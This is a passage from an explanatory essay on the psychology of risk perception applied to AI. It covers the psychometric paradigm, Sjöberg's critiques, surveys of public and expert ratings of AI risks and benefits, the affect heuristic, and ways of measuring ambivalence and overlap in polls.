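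Nuclear power ranked as the riskiest of the 30 items among the League members and a group of students, eighth among members of a business and professional club, and twentieth among experts on risk. According to *Rating the Risks*, an early article by Slovic's group, the experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores followed annual deaths only loosely. Part of the difference lay in what lay people imagined could go wrong. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A major official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

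The public was not necessarily wrong. Slovic and colleagues report in *Facts vs. Fears* that official reviewers of that safety study were certain it had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much. The probabilities of rare disasters from a new technology, including advanced AI, come from models and judgment because there are too few disasters to count.

Reassurance can also backfire. *Facts vs. Fears* describes an engineer who explains why each way that buried nuclear waste might leak is very unlikely, but whose audience leaves thinking about how many ways it could leak. People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine or remember it, a mental shortcut psychologists call availability. Some pioneers of recombinant DNA research publicly raised remote dangers of their own work, but soon regretted it as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Anyone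 who warns about AI runs the same risk, though a danger that is easy to imagine may also be real.

### The study thirty-five years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded eight who clearly had not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75 participants, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. The task took about 90 minutes and paid $3, which gave participants little incentive to think carefully about hazards such as food colouring.

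The order of the hazards had barely changed since 1978. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean identical orders. Handguns (77), nuclear power (64), smoking (56) and fire fighting (56) had the highest perceived risks. The same two factors together explained 84% of the variation, but their shares were more equal than in 1978. Unknown risk explained 47%, down from 59%, and dread risk explained 37%, up from 21%.

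People had become more tolerant overall. They found 66% of the risks acceptable as they were and wanted 26% reduced. The change may reflect real improvements in safety, or differences between the online workers sampled and the socially active members of the Oregon League.

Nuclear power, for example, had a perceived risk of 64, and the people who rated risks thought on average that it should be 2.5 times safer. That put its acceptable risk at about 25, roughly the risk they saw in high-school and college football. The group that rated benefits wanted nuclear power to be 2.7 times safer and gave it a benefit of 58, the ninth highest of the 30.

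On average, this sample rated nuclear power as very dangerous (64) and quite useful (58), and wanted it much safer. These averages resemble American attitudes to AI, except that Americans are less sure of AI's benefits. But different people rated the risk and the benefit, so the study can't show that anyone held both views.

Other results show why it is risky to rely on any single number. Participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with the present risk from handguns. They may have had good reasons, but in a group of 33, a few extreme answers can shift the average a long way. Fox-Glassman and Weber say that both their sample and the original one were too small for detailed comparisons between the two years.

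Nuclear power moved farther on the map than any other item. In 1978 it was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk but still had the highest rating of all 30 items for gut-level dread. People had grown used to nuclear power but still dreaded it, so familiarity alone may not calm fears about AI.

### A separate place for involuntary risk

Starr thought voluntariness was the key to whether people accept a risk, but psychometric studies have not consistently linked it to the same factor. In 1978 the voluntariness scale loaded almost entirely on the unknown factor (0.89, compared with 0.03 on dread). In 2013 it loaded about equally on unknown risk (0.64) and dread (0.65). Control shifted even further, from mostly unknown risk to mostly dread.

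*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analyses three datasets on how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatal consequences formed one factor, while being unknown to scientists and to the public belonged to another. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

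The evidence is limited to infectious diseases and vaccines, and it comes from a period when governments restricted movement and some employers required vaccination, which gave Americans unusual reason to think about choice. And if a third factor appears for only half of the hazards, it may not appear for AI. Still, the finding matters for consent. If involuntariness were just part of dread, then measuring how much people dread a technology would also measure whether they feel it has been forced on them, and a campaign that calmed the dread would settle both. If the two are separate, people can be calm about a technology and still object that nobody asked them, or dread a dangerous operation they have freely chosen.

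An older analysis by Slovic and colleagues points the same way. Across the average ratings of the 30 hazards, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread and practically none (−0.05) with voluntariness. People did not rate a risk as larger because it was involuntary. Starr's claim could still be true, because it was about which risks people accept, and a person may refuse a small risk because someone else made the decision. A pollster who asks only how concerned people are about AI therefore learns little about whether they feel it is being imposed on them.

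The voluntariness scale is a crude measure of consent because it covers whether people in general take on a risk voluntarily, not whether the respondent agreed to it or minds that she didn't. Ratings also depend on what counts as a choice. Starr classed driving and flying as involuntary, but in 2013 motor vehicles scored 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint.

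Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that, after controlling for the other eight scales, people rated a hazard as more beneficial the more involuntary it seemed, by about 16 points for each step on the scale. They suggest that society is more likely to impose a risk on its members when the benefit is large, which leaves open whether it should. Electric power, which had the highest benefit score, is a good example.

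### Sjöberg's objections

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. He accepts that its results recur, but argues that this is because almost all the studies use the same misleading method. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimates that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variance in individual people's ratings before they are averaged.

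An invented example shows how averaging can make a model look better than it is. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a part that everyone shares, with a variance of 1, and a personal part, with a variance of 4. A model that predicts the shared part perfectly explains 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. If 75 people rate each hazard and their personal parts are unrelated, averaging their ratings shrinks the personal variance to 4 ÷ 75, or about 0.05. The same model now explains 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%, of the variance in the average ratings, although it predicts individual ratings no better than before.

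Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noticed this problem in the 1980s and tested for it in their own data. Using ratings from 95 lay people, they checked whether those who dreaded a given hazard more also thought it riskier. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards, but averaged only 0.19 among people judging the same hazard. For fatal consequences, it fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, which seems to overstate the result.

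The researchers also had reasons to expect low figures for individuals. People make careless mistakes, and some avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Averaging removes much of this noise, but it remains in individual ratings. And if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if it is why they all fear it. A different team avoided the last problem by recruiting 367 people who were likely to disagree, including members of an environmental group, students, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found across hazards also appeared between individuals in this group.

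*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) later defended the general approach, concluding that the classic factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought. It used two factors, one for catastrophic potential and one for social and personal exposure, so it supports that approach more than the familiar pair of dread and unknown risk.

Both sides are partly right because they are asking different questions. Averages are the right data for explaining why the public dreads reactors more than X-ray machines, and the model does this well. Sjöberg's criticism is largely correct when the question is why one person dreads reactors and a neighbour doesn't. The puzzle about AI is mostly about individuals, since it concerns how the same person can be both afraid and hopeful, or why two people who read the same news reach different views.

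Sjöberg also thinks the standard scales leave out something important. Many people object to a technology because it seems to tamper with nature, and none of the nine scales measures that objection. In two large surveys, he found that seeing a technology as tampering with nature predicted the perceived risk of nuclear waste and of a Chernobyl-style disaster much better than the usual dimensions did, and that those dimensions added little or nothing once he included it. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) describes it as an important factor in whether people accept technology generally.

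If he is right, some opposition to superintelligence may have little to do with the odds of catastrophe. Someone who thinks humans should not create a mind greater than their own would still object if it were proved safe. Some of the Americans who told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that expert-level AI should never exist may think this way, although the institute did not ask them why.

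Sjöberg also questions the role of dread. In *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception* (2000), he reports that fear was only weakly related to perceived risk. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that researchers have measured dread badly, because respondents rate whether people in general dread a hazard, which may not be how they feel themselves. He prefers to explain perceived risk by a person's attitude to the hazard, her sensitivity to risks of all kinds and her specific fear of the hazard, which together explain well over 30% to 40% of the variance. This is an improvement, but it is partly circular, since someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to call it risky. It also leaves open why she dislikes it.

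Sjöberg also disagrees with Slovic's group about experts. He finds that experts see risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be far smaller. If this pattern held for AI, AI company staff would rate its danger low, yet some of them, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, publicly give high estimates.

### What the model can and cannot predict

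The psychometric model predicts well which hazards a population will think risky on average. In 2013 its two factors, dread and unknown risk, explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards. Dread raised perceived risk, but unknown risk lowered it by about as much, so a well-understood hazard such as smoking seemed riskier than an obscure one. This gives little support to the common idea that people fear whatever is new and mysterious, and Sjöberg also found that novelty has little effect. Alarm about AI is more likely to come from what people think it could do than from its being new.

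The model is much worse at predicting what people will accept. The two factors explained only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk, and adding perceived benefit did not improve the prediction. In 1978, people mostly wanted the largest reductions in the risks they thought greatest. By 2013, that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but people thought that risk should stay about where it was. So AI isn't the only thing that many people regard as very dangerous and still don't want to stop.

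The model can't establish whether a danger is real, and it predicts little about any particular person. The 30 activities also did not include AI. If people see advanced AI as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, the model implies that they will rate it as very risky and want strict regulation, but researchers have to ask people whether they see it that way. To find out whether the people who fear AI also hope to benefit from it, researchers must ask the same people about both its risks and its benefits, which the 1978 design did not do.

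## How do people rate the risks and benefits of AI?

The public sees some risk in nearly everything AI might do, but people view a possible development much more favorably if they think it would be useful. Academics who work on AI see less risk and more benefit than the public does. But specialists in AI's dangers think a catastrophe within five years is quite possible, so experts are not consistently less worried about AI than laypeople.

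### AI on the nine scales

People have rated AI on all nine scales of the psychometric paradigm. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. One group of 1,506 rated how risky the items seemed, and another 2,360 people rated them on the nine scales.

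We can learn little from the norms about fear of advanced AI, however. Participants saw only the words "artificial intelligence", so one person may have pictured a chess program and another a robot uprising. They also finished on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hussain and colleagues were testing how well the scales predict perceived risk in general, so they analysed the 1,004 items as a set and used AI only as an example.

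Their results raise a doubt about the two-factor map of hazards. Two dimensions still accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the ratings, but the larger one accounted for most of that, and the smaller was barely stronger than the next three. The larger dimension combined dread with fatal consequences and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Newness, and whether the people exposed know the risk, were at least as closely tied to the larger dimension as to the smaller one. Someone who says that AI scores high on both dread and unknown risk may therefore be counting much the same thing twice.

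Nobody appears to have rated an AI catastrophe, rather than AI itself, on the nine scales, so most of the ratings have to be inferred.

| Question about the risk | Likely answer for an AI catastrophe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do people take it on by choice? | Involuntary | Inference: nobody could opt out |
| How soon does death or injury follow? | Unclear | Inference: insiders' deadlines range from one year to ten |
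| Do the people exposed know the risk? | Not precisely | Inference: the public has heard warnings, but the odds are guesses |
| Does science know the risk? | Not known | Inference: researchers' estimates run from almost nothing to 99.99% |
| Can skill or care prevent death? | Uncontrollable | Related polling: 61% of American voters expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligence |
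| Is the risk new? | New | Inference, although stories about hostile machines are old |
| Does it kill people singly or in large numbers? | Catastrophic | True by definition |
| Do people live with it calmly? | Dread | Related polling: 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival |
| Are the consequences fatal? | Fatal | True by definition of extinction, but not of every loss of control |

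The evidence on control is weaker than it looks. The original scale measures whether people exposed to a risk could save themselves through skill or care, which is different from whether voters doubt that humanity will control superintelligence. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020), a German survey of 891 people about AI in lending, recruitment and medicine, gives some indirect support. In medicine, people felt little threat from an AI that recognised an illness or recommended a treatment, but were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment by itself.

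Two of the answers in the table follow from the word "catastrophe", so researchers learn nothing from them. Anyone would likewise call a meltdown that killed thousands catastrophic and fatal. The participants in 1978 rated activities, such as nuclear power, rather than outcomes, such as meltdowns. It would be more useful to know how people rate building advanced AI, and in particular whether they think it could end in mass death. The polls on human survival suggest that many Americans think it could.

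### Seventy-one things AI might do

The most detailed ratings of AI's risks and benefits come from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, surveyed 1,100 members of an online panel, selected to resemble the German population. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements that began "In 10 years, AI ..."

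For each statement, people rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. They answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to 100. A likelihood of 18 means that the average answer was just under 4 out of 6, slightly on the "will happen" side, not that people saw an 18% chance.

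For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academics who work on AI to rate the same statements. The table lists the public's score first, then the academics'.

| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −27 / −62 | −66 / −92 |
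| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −24 / −33 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 / −6 | 49 / 16 | 5 / 12 | −22 / −4 |
| independently writes news | 56 / 81 | 50 / 70 | −4 / −11 | −23 / −39 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 / 60 | 36 / −11 | 22 / 55 | 4 / 50 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 / 79 | 21 / 5 | 32 / 54 | 16 / 61 |
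| improves our health | 20 / 69 | 5 / −19 | 31 / 61 | 24 / 56 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −5 / 15 | −20 / −4 |

The German public tended to expect that AI would escape human control within ten years, but not that it would destroy humanity. They rated only three of the 71 statements as safer than the midpoint. These were that AI would be humorous, that it would create valuable art, and that it would keep old people company. Only 16 statements had a positive overall value, partly because the researchers included many unpleasant ones. But even the hopeful statement that AI would create many jobs got a risk score of 29 and a slightly negative value.

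When Brauner and colleagues asked what AI governance should mainly aim for, 45% chose human control and supervision. Transparency came next with 13%.

Scores for individual statements may be unreliable. The public gave the destruction of humanity an overall value of −43, the same as AI "leads to personal loneliness", although they were asked to assume that each event came true. It's hard to believe that Germans would mind the two equally. Each person gave 75 ratings and answered other questions, typically in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments. About 230 members of the public rated each statement, but only about 25 academics did, so the academics' scores for individual statements are even less reliable.

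### Why benefit seems to count for more than risk

Brauner's team also wanted to know whether risk or benefit does more to shape people's overall view of a prospect. They used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. With the public's average scores for the 71 statements, it gave:

overall value ≈ 1.4 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

When people rated two statements about AI as equally risky but one as 10 points more beneficial, that statement tended to have an overall value 7 points higher. An extra 10 points of risk tended to lower the value by only 5. A formula combining the risk and benefit ratings explains 96% of the variation in value between the statements. For AI that humans can no longer control, which had a risk of 57 and a benefit of −24, the formula predicts a value of about −44, and the actual score was −46. It fits the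 other statements about as well.

The weights above come from comparing statements, but comparing people by their average ratings shows the same pattern. Among the public, the weight was +0.70 for benefit and −0.36 for risk. Germans who like AI therefore seem to do so mainly because they think it is useful, and differences in perceived danger seem to matter less.

Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating benefits is key to positive attitudes towards AI. Their data support this only weakly, because each participant rated risk, benefit and value within seconds of each other. Statements that seemed riskier also seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit (−0.64). Someone who simply dislikes the idea of AI judges might rate them unfavorably on all three scales without weighing their risks and benefits. If the dislike came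 first, persuading that person that AI judges are useful might not change their view.

Respondents did not say whether AI should be allowed to do any of these things or how much risk they would accept, so the formula does not show that people will tolerate danger if the rewards are large enough. A person can be glad that AI will diagnose illnesses and still want it to be ten times safer first. In the 2013 repeat of the psychometric study, perceived benefit did not help predict how much risk people would accept.

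The formula also can't reliably predict how people would rate technologies that are both extremely dangerous and extremely useful, because the survey didn't include any. Taken literally, it gives a prospect with the maximum risk and the maximum benefit a value of 22, which would make it about as popular as better health. The public gave 14 statements a risk score above 50 and rated all of them more useless than useful. Medical diagnoses had the highest benefit score, 32, and a modest risk score of 21. Transformative AI might bring both cures and a chance of extinction, but no statement combined the two.

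The weights may also differ between countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI, yet they gave risk and benefit almost equal weight (−0.46 and +0.48). The German participants gave risk about half the weight of benefit (−0.34 and +0.72). Both groups were small convenience samples, so the figures are only weak evidence that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still pay close attention to its risks.

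### Are the experts calmer?

On average, the academics in Brauner's study rated AI as less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and perceived risk had less effect on their overall view of it. They were especially sceptical about the outcomes that frighten people most. They rated the likelihood that AI would escape human control at −24, while the public rated it at 18.

But they saw more personal risk than the public did in AI writing the news, favouring certain groups of people (62 against 38) and supervising behaviour in public (62 against 46). They worried mostly about harms that were already visible or that would come from people misusing AI.

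Brauner's team recruited these academics by writing to about 450 AI researchers from their own networks, recent publications and conferences, and asking them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 77 lived in Germany, and fewer than half described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority on AI. The academics' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample. Older people in that sample saw slightly more risk, so age may explain a little of the gap. The team had published both sets of results by August 2025, and academics who then doubted that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years might well answer differently now.

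A different group of experts was much more alarmed. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts came from the AI industry, academia, government and the community (University of Queensland, 2026), and included safety specialists at the British and Korean AI safety institutes (MIT, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

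For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 at 10% or more, assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. The chance was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). Assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts' estimates fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 9% for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Even then, they put the chance at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

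"Catastrophe" here included events much milder than extinction. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did harm to privacy or democracy on a civilisational scale, or more than $100 billion in damage, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The 272 experts were therefore giving a one in ten chance of a catastrophe in this broader sense by 2030, not of human extinction.

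The 18 risks can't simply be combined into one probability because they overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but overlap makes that calculation unreliable. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

The experts rated the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but as having little or moderate responsibility for reducing them. They assigned most of that responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The experts' view supports rating an AI catastrophe as involuntary.

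The specialists' odds are probably on the high side. They volunteered for a survey about AI risk, and people who choose to study a danger tend to take it seriously. Each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

The choice of respondents can strongly affect a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey at Harvard of 89 people who attended a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was already 50% before the talk, and rose to 70% after it. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate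 and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it.

The old pattern doesn't carry over to AI in any simple way. Slovic's risk experts could go by annual deaths, but experts have to forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe, and their forecasts depend heavily on what they study. The specialists in the Delphi study are the closest counterparts to Slovic's experts, and they were alarmed. The calmer academics mostly build or study AI systems, and some of them are more like reactor designers than risk assessors. To find out which group is typical of experts, a researcher would have to ask random samples of AI researchers, risk specialists and the public about the same event by the same date.

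## Can one person be both afraid of AI and excited by it?

Many people are both afraid of AI and excited by it, but survey averages rarely show how many. A well-known theory in the psychology of risk suggests that few people should feel both, because those who feel bad about a technology tend to think it both dangerous and useless. The evidence supports a weaker version of the theory, in which fear reduces hope but doesn't remove it.

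### One feeling behind two judgments

People who rate hazards usually see the riskier ones as less useful. They think of smoking and food additives as risky and not very beneficial, and of vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and not very risky. In the real world, risk and benefit should, if anything, go together, because people tend to ban or abandon dangerous activities that do little good.

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to liking. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) developed this idea into a theory in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They proposed that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things and consult those feelings when they make judgments. The affect heuristic is the shortcut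 of judging both a thing's risks and its benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone asked how dangerous nuclear power is can answer from how she feels about it, which is much quicker than weighing radiation against electricity.

If the theory holds for AI, people who fear AI will see few benefits in it, and people who expect it to cure diseases will see little danger. The public would then fall largely into two camps, so if a poll found half the population excited and half nervous, the excited and the nervous would mostly be different people.

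### Changing one judgment by informing the other

Finucane's team tested the theory in two experiments, the first of which used time pressure. Weighing pros and cons takes longer than reacting with a feeling, so if feelings link judgments of risk and benefit, hurrying people should strengthen the link. The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

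For AI, the important question is whether people who see more risk in something also see less benefit in it. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the unhurried ones. For nuclear power the figures were −0.30 and −0.07, so an unhurried student who thought it dangerous was about as likely as other unhurried students to think it useful.

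These figures are imprecise because each group had fewer than 30 students, but they suggest that quick surveys make fear and hope seem more incompatible than they are. Brauner's German survey, which people answered quickly, may have had this effect.

The second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks would also change their view of its benefits, and vice versa. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each group's texts argued one of four things: that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. No text discussed both risks and benefits.

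One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained nothing about benefits.

Individual students' ratings were less predictable than the averages. The texts moved the intended rating in only half of the attempts. When they succeeded, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency that many people don't follow on any given occasion.

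Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each kind of text changed the rating it did not discuss.

| What people read | Predicted effect | Average change on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |
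| The benefit is high | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who learned that a technology was not very useful did not come to see it as more dangerous. If AI works the same way, warnings about its dangers will make it seem less useful, but disappointing products won't make it seem more frightening.

The insiders' warnings of September 2026 are at best a weak test of the first half of that claim. Quinnipiac found that people expected as much good from AI in their daily lives that month as in March, but the warnings were about future systems.

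### Feelings or subtraction

Neither experiment proves that feelings cause the pattern. Efendic and colleagues point out that their replication, like the original, shows that the two judgments move in opposite directions but not why. They mention, for instance, that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

An older explanation is that people subtract benefit from risk when they rate a hazard, even if researchers ask only about risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reached this conclusion in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* by reanalysing ratings that Slovic's group had collected from 175 people on 90 products, technologies and activities. After allowing for expected deaths, threats to future generations and other features, they found that hazards offering more pleasure or economic gain had lower risk ratings. Benefits were linked about twice as strongly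 to lower dread as to lower perceived risk, so they seem to reduce gut-level fear in particular.

Subtraction could also explain the Oregon results, since a student who learned that nuclear power was useful would then report a lower net risk. The Australian results are harder to explain this way. Subtracting takes effort, so hurrying people should have weakened the pattern, but it seems to have strengthened it. This evidence is weak, though, because one of the main differences between the hurried and unhurried groups was only of borderline statistical significance.

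Which explanation is right affects how we should read surveys about AI. If people answer from a single feeling, a low risk rating means that AI doesn't seem very dangerous to them. If they subtract the benefits from the risks before answering, a low risk rating may mean that they think AI is dangerous but worth it, and surveys will undercount the people who see both great risk and great benefit.

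### Measuring mixed feelings

The rival account holds that good and bad evaluations of a thing are partly separate, so a person can hold strong evaluations of both kinds at the same time, which is called ambivalence. According to *Robocalypse?*, a study of attitudes to robots, researchers have linked ambivalence to unpleasant feelings, delayed choices and more systematic thinking. The tendency to delay might help explain why so many people want AI to slow down rather than stop, but the polls on the pace of AI did not measure ambivalence.

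Ordinary survey questions are bad at detecting ambivalence. On a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", someone who is torn and someone who doesn't care will both choose the middle. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* argues that neutral ratings of robots hide ambivalence in this way. It describes research on older people who wanted a robot's help around the house but feared becoming dependent on a machine or losing human contact. Some still had mixed feelings after living with a robot for three weeks.

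A better method is to ask two questions. One is how positive a person's good thoughts about AI are, leaving aside the bad ones (P), and the other is how negative her bad thoughts are, leaving aside the good ones (N). A standard formula then combines the answers:

ambivalence = (P + N) ÷ 2 − |P − N|

The first part is the average strength of the two evaluations. The second part subtracts the gap between them, because a person who leans heavily one way is not very torn.

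Suppose the schoolteacher who hopes AI will cure her son but fears a catastrophe rates her hopes and fears from 1 to 7. She gives her hopes a 6 and her fears a 5. Her ambivalence score is the average, 5.5, minus the gap, 1, which is 4.5. Her brother, an enthusiast, gives his hopes a 6 and his fears a 1. His average is 3.5 and his gap is 5, so his score is −1.5.

A colleague who has hardly thought about AI answers 1 and 1, and scores 1. On a single line from negative to positive, the colleague and the teacher would land almost side by side, although only the teacher lies awake over AI. But someone with moderate feelings on both sides, 4 and 4, scores 4 under the formula, nearly as high as the teacher. Researchers therefore need to look at P and N as well as the combined score.

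### Do questionnaires find one attitude or two?

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Schepman and Rodway published in 2020, is the best-known questionnaire that measures positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. According to *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), it showed that the two can coexist and do not simply mirror each other. Schepman and Rodway later linked positive attitudes to trust in general, and negative attitudes to distrust of corporations. This is good evidence that the two are partly separate, because if they were opposite ends of one attitude, anything linked to more of one should be linked to less of the other.

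*The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI* found a similar division among adolescents. Its questionnaire had four positive statements, such as that advances in AI often improve living conditions, and four negative ones, such as that AI may endanger people's health. A statistical model with two factors, one for each set, fitted the answers well. This is limited evidence that one person can hold both attitudes, because such a model can also fit when the two factors are so strongly opposed that almost nobody scores high on both.

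Other researchers measure a single attitude. *Attitudes towards AI* aims to build a one-dimensional scale running from aversion to enthusiasm. A review, *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reports that another short scale, the AIAS-4, has remained one-dimensional in multiple languages. These results don't rule out ambivalence. Researchers who want a single dimension choose questions that fit it, so their success shows that people differ in how much they like AI overall. Two people who like AI equally overall could still differ in how torn they are about it.

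Both kinds of scale are probably partly right. People seem to have a general leaning for or against AI, and the affect heuristic would lead them to judge its risks and benefits in line with that leaning. They also seem to have particular hopes and fears that don't follow from it.

### What averages can prove

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth round of the polling company's AI Monitor, reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost level worldwide and claims that "increasingly, it's the same people feeling both". The survey covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries. On average, 51% agreed that products and services using AI made them excited, and 50% that these made them nervous.

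Those averages could describe a public in which half the people are excited and the other half are nervous, or one in which half feel both emotions and the other half feel neither.

Averages do set limits on the overlap. In Ipsos' figures for India, AI excites 79% of people and makes 63% nervous. Out of 100 people, that would be 79 excited and 63 nervous, which adds up to 142, so at least 42 must feel both. In general, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if that is negative, and the largest is the smaller of the two percentages.

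The same calculation works for a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which asked people whether they were optimistic about AI and whether they were worried about it.

| Survey | Excited or optimistic | Nervous or worried | Least possible share feeling both | Share if the feelings were unrelated | Greatest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, average of 32 countries | 51% | 50% | 1% | 26% | 50% |
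| Ipsos, India | 79% | 63% | 42% | 50% | 63% |
| Ipsos, United States | 33% | 64% | 0% | 21% | 33% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries | 68% | 61% | 29% | 41% | 61% |

More than half of Indians who are excited about AI must also be nervous about it, and at least two-thirds of those who are nervous must also be excited. In the United States the two groups might not overlap at all, and at least 31% of adults were nervous without being excited.

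The averages don't support the word "increasingly." For the 2025 round, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reported that 52% were excited and 53% were nervous across 30 countries, so at least 5% must have been both. The equivalent minimum for 2026 was 1%. The true overlap may still have grown, since these are only minimums and the set of countries changed.

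India's 42% may be inflated because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and anyone who agrees with both of Ipsos' statements will look torn. Pew's question about concern and excitement avoids this problem by allowing only one answer, and 39% of Indians still chose "equally both". Habitual agreement is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 42%.

The Melbourne survey's figures fit least well with a strict version of the affect heuristic. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), 73% of people reported benefits from AI and 79% were concerned about negative outcomes, so at least 52% must have done both. Many of these benefits may have been small, such as a faster way to find information, and the negative outcomes ranged from losing human contact to losing jobs. The result therefore shows that people who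 worry about AI often find it useful, but not that they both dread it and long for it.

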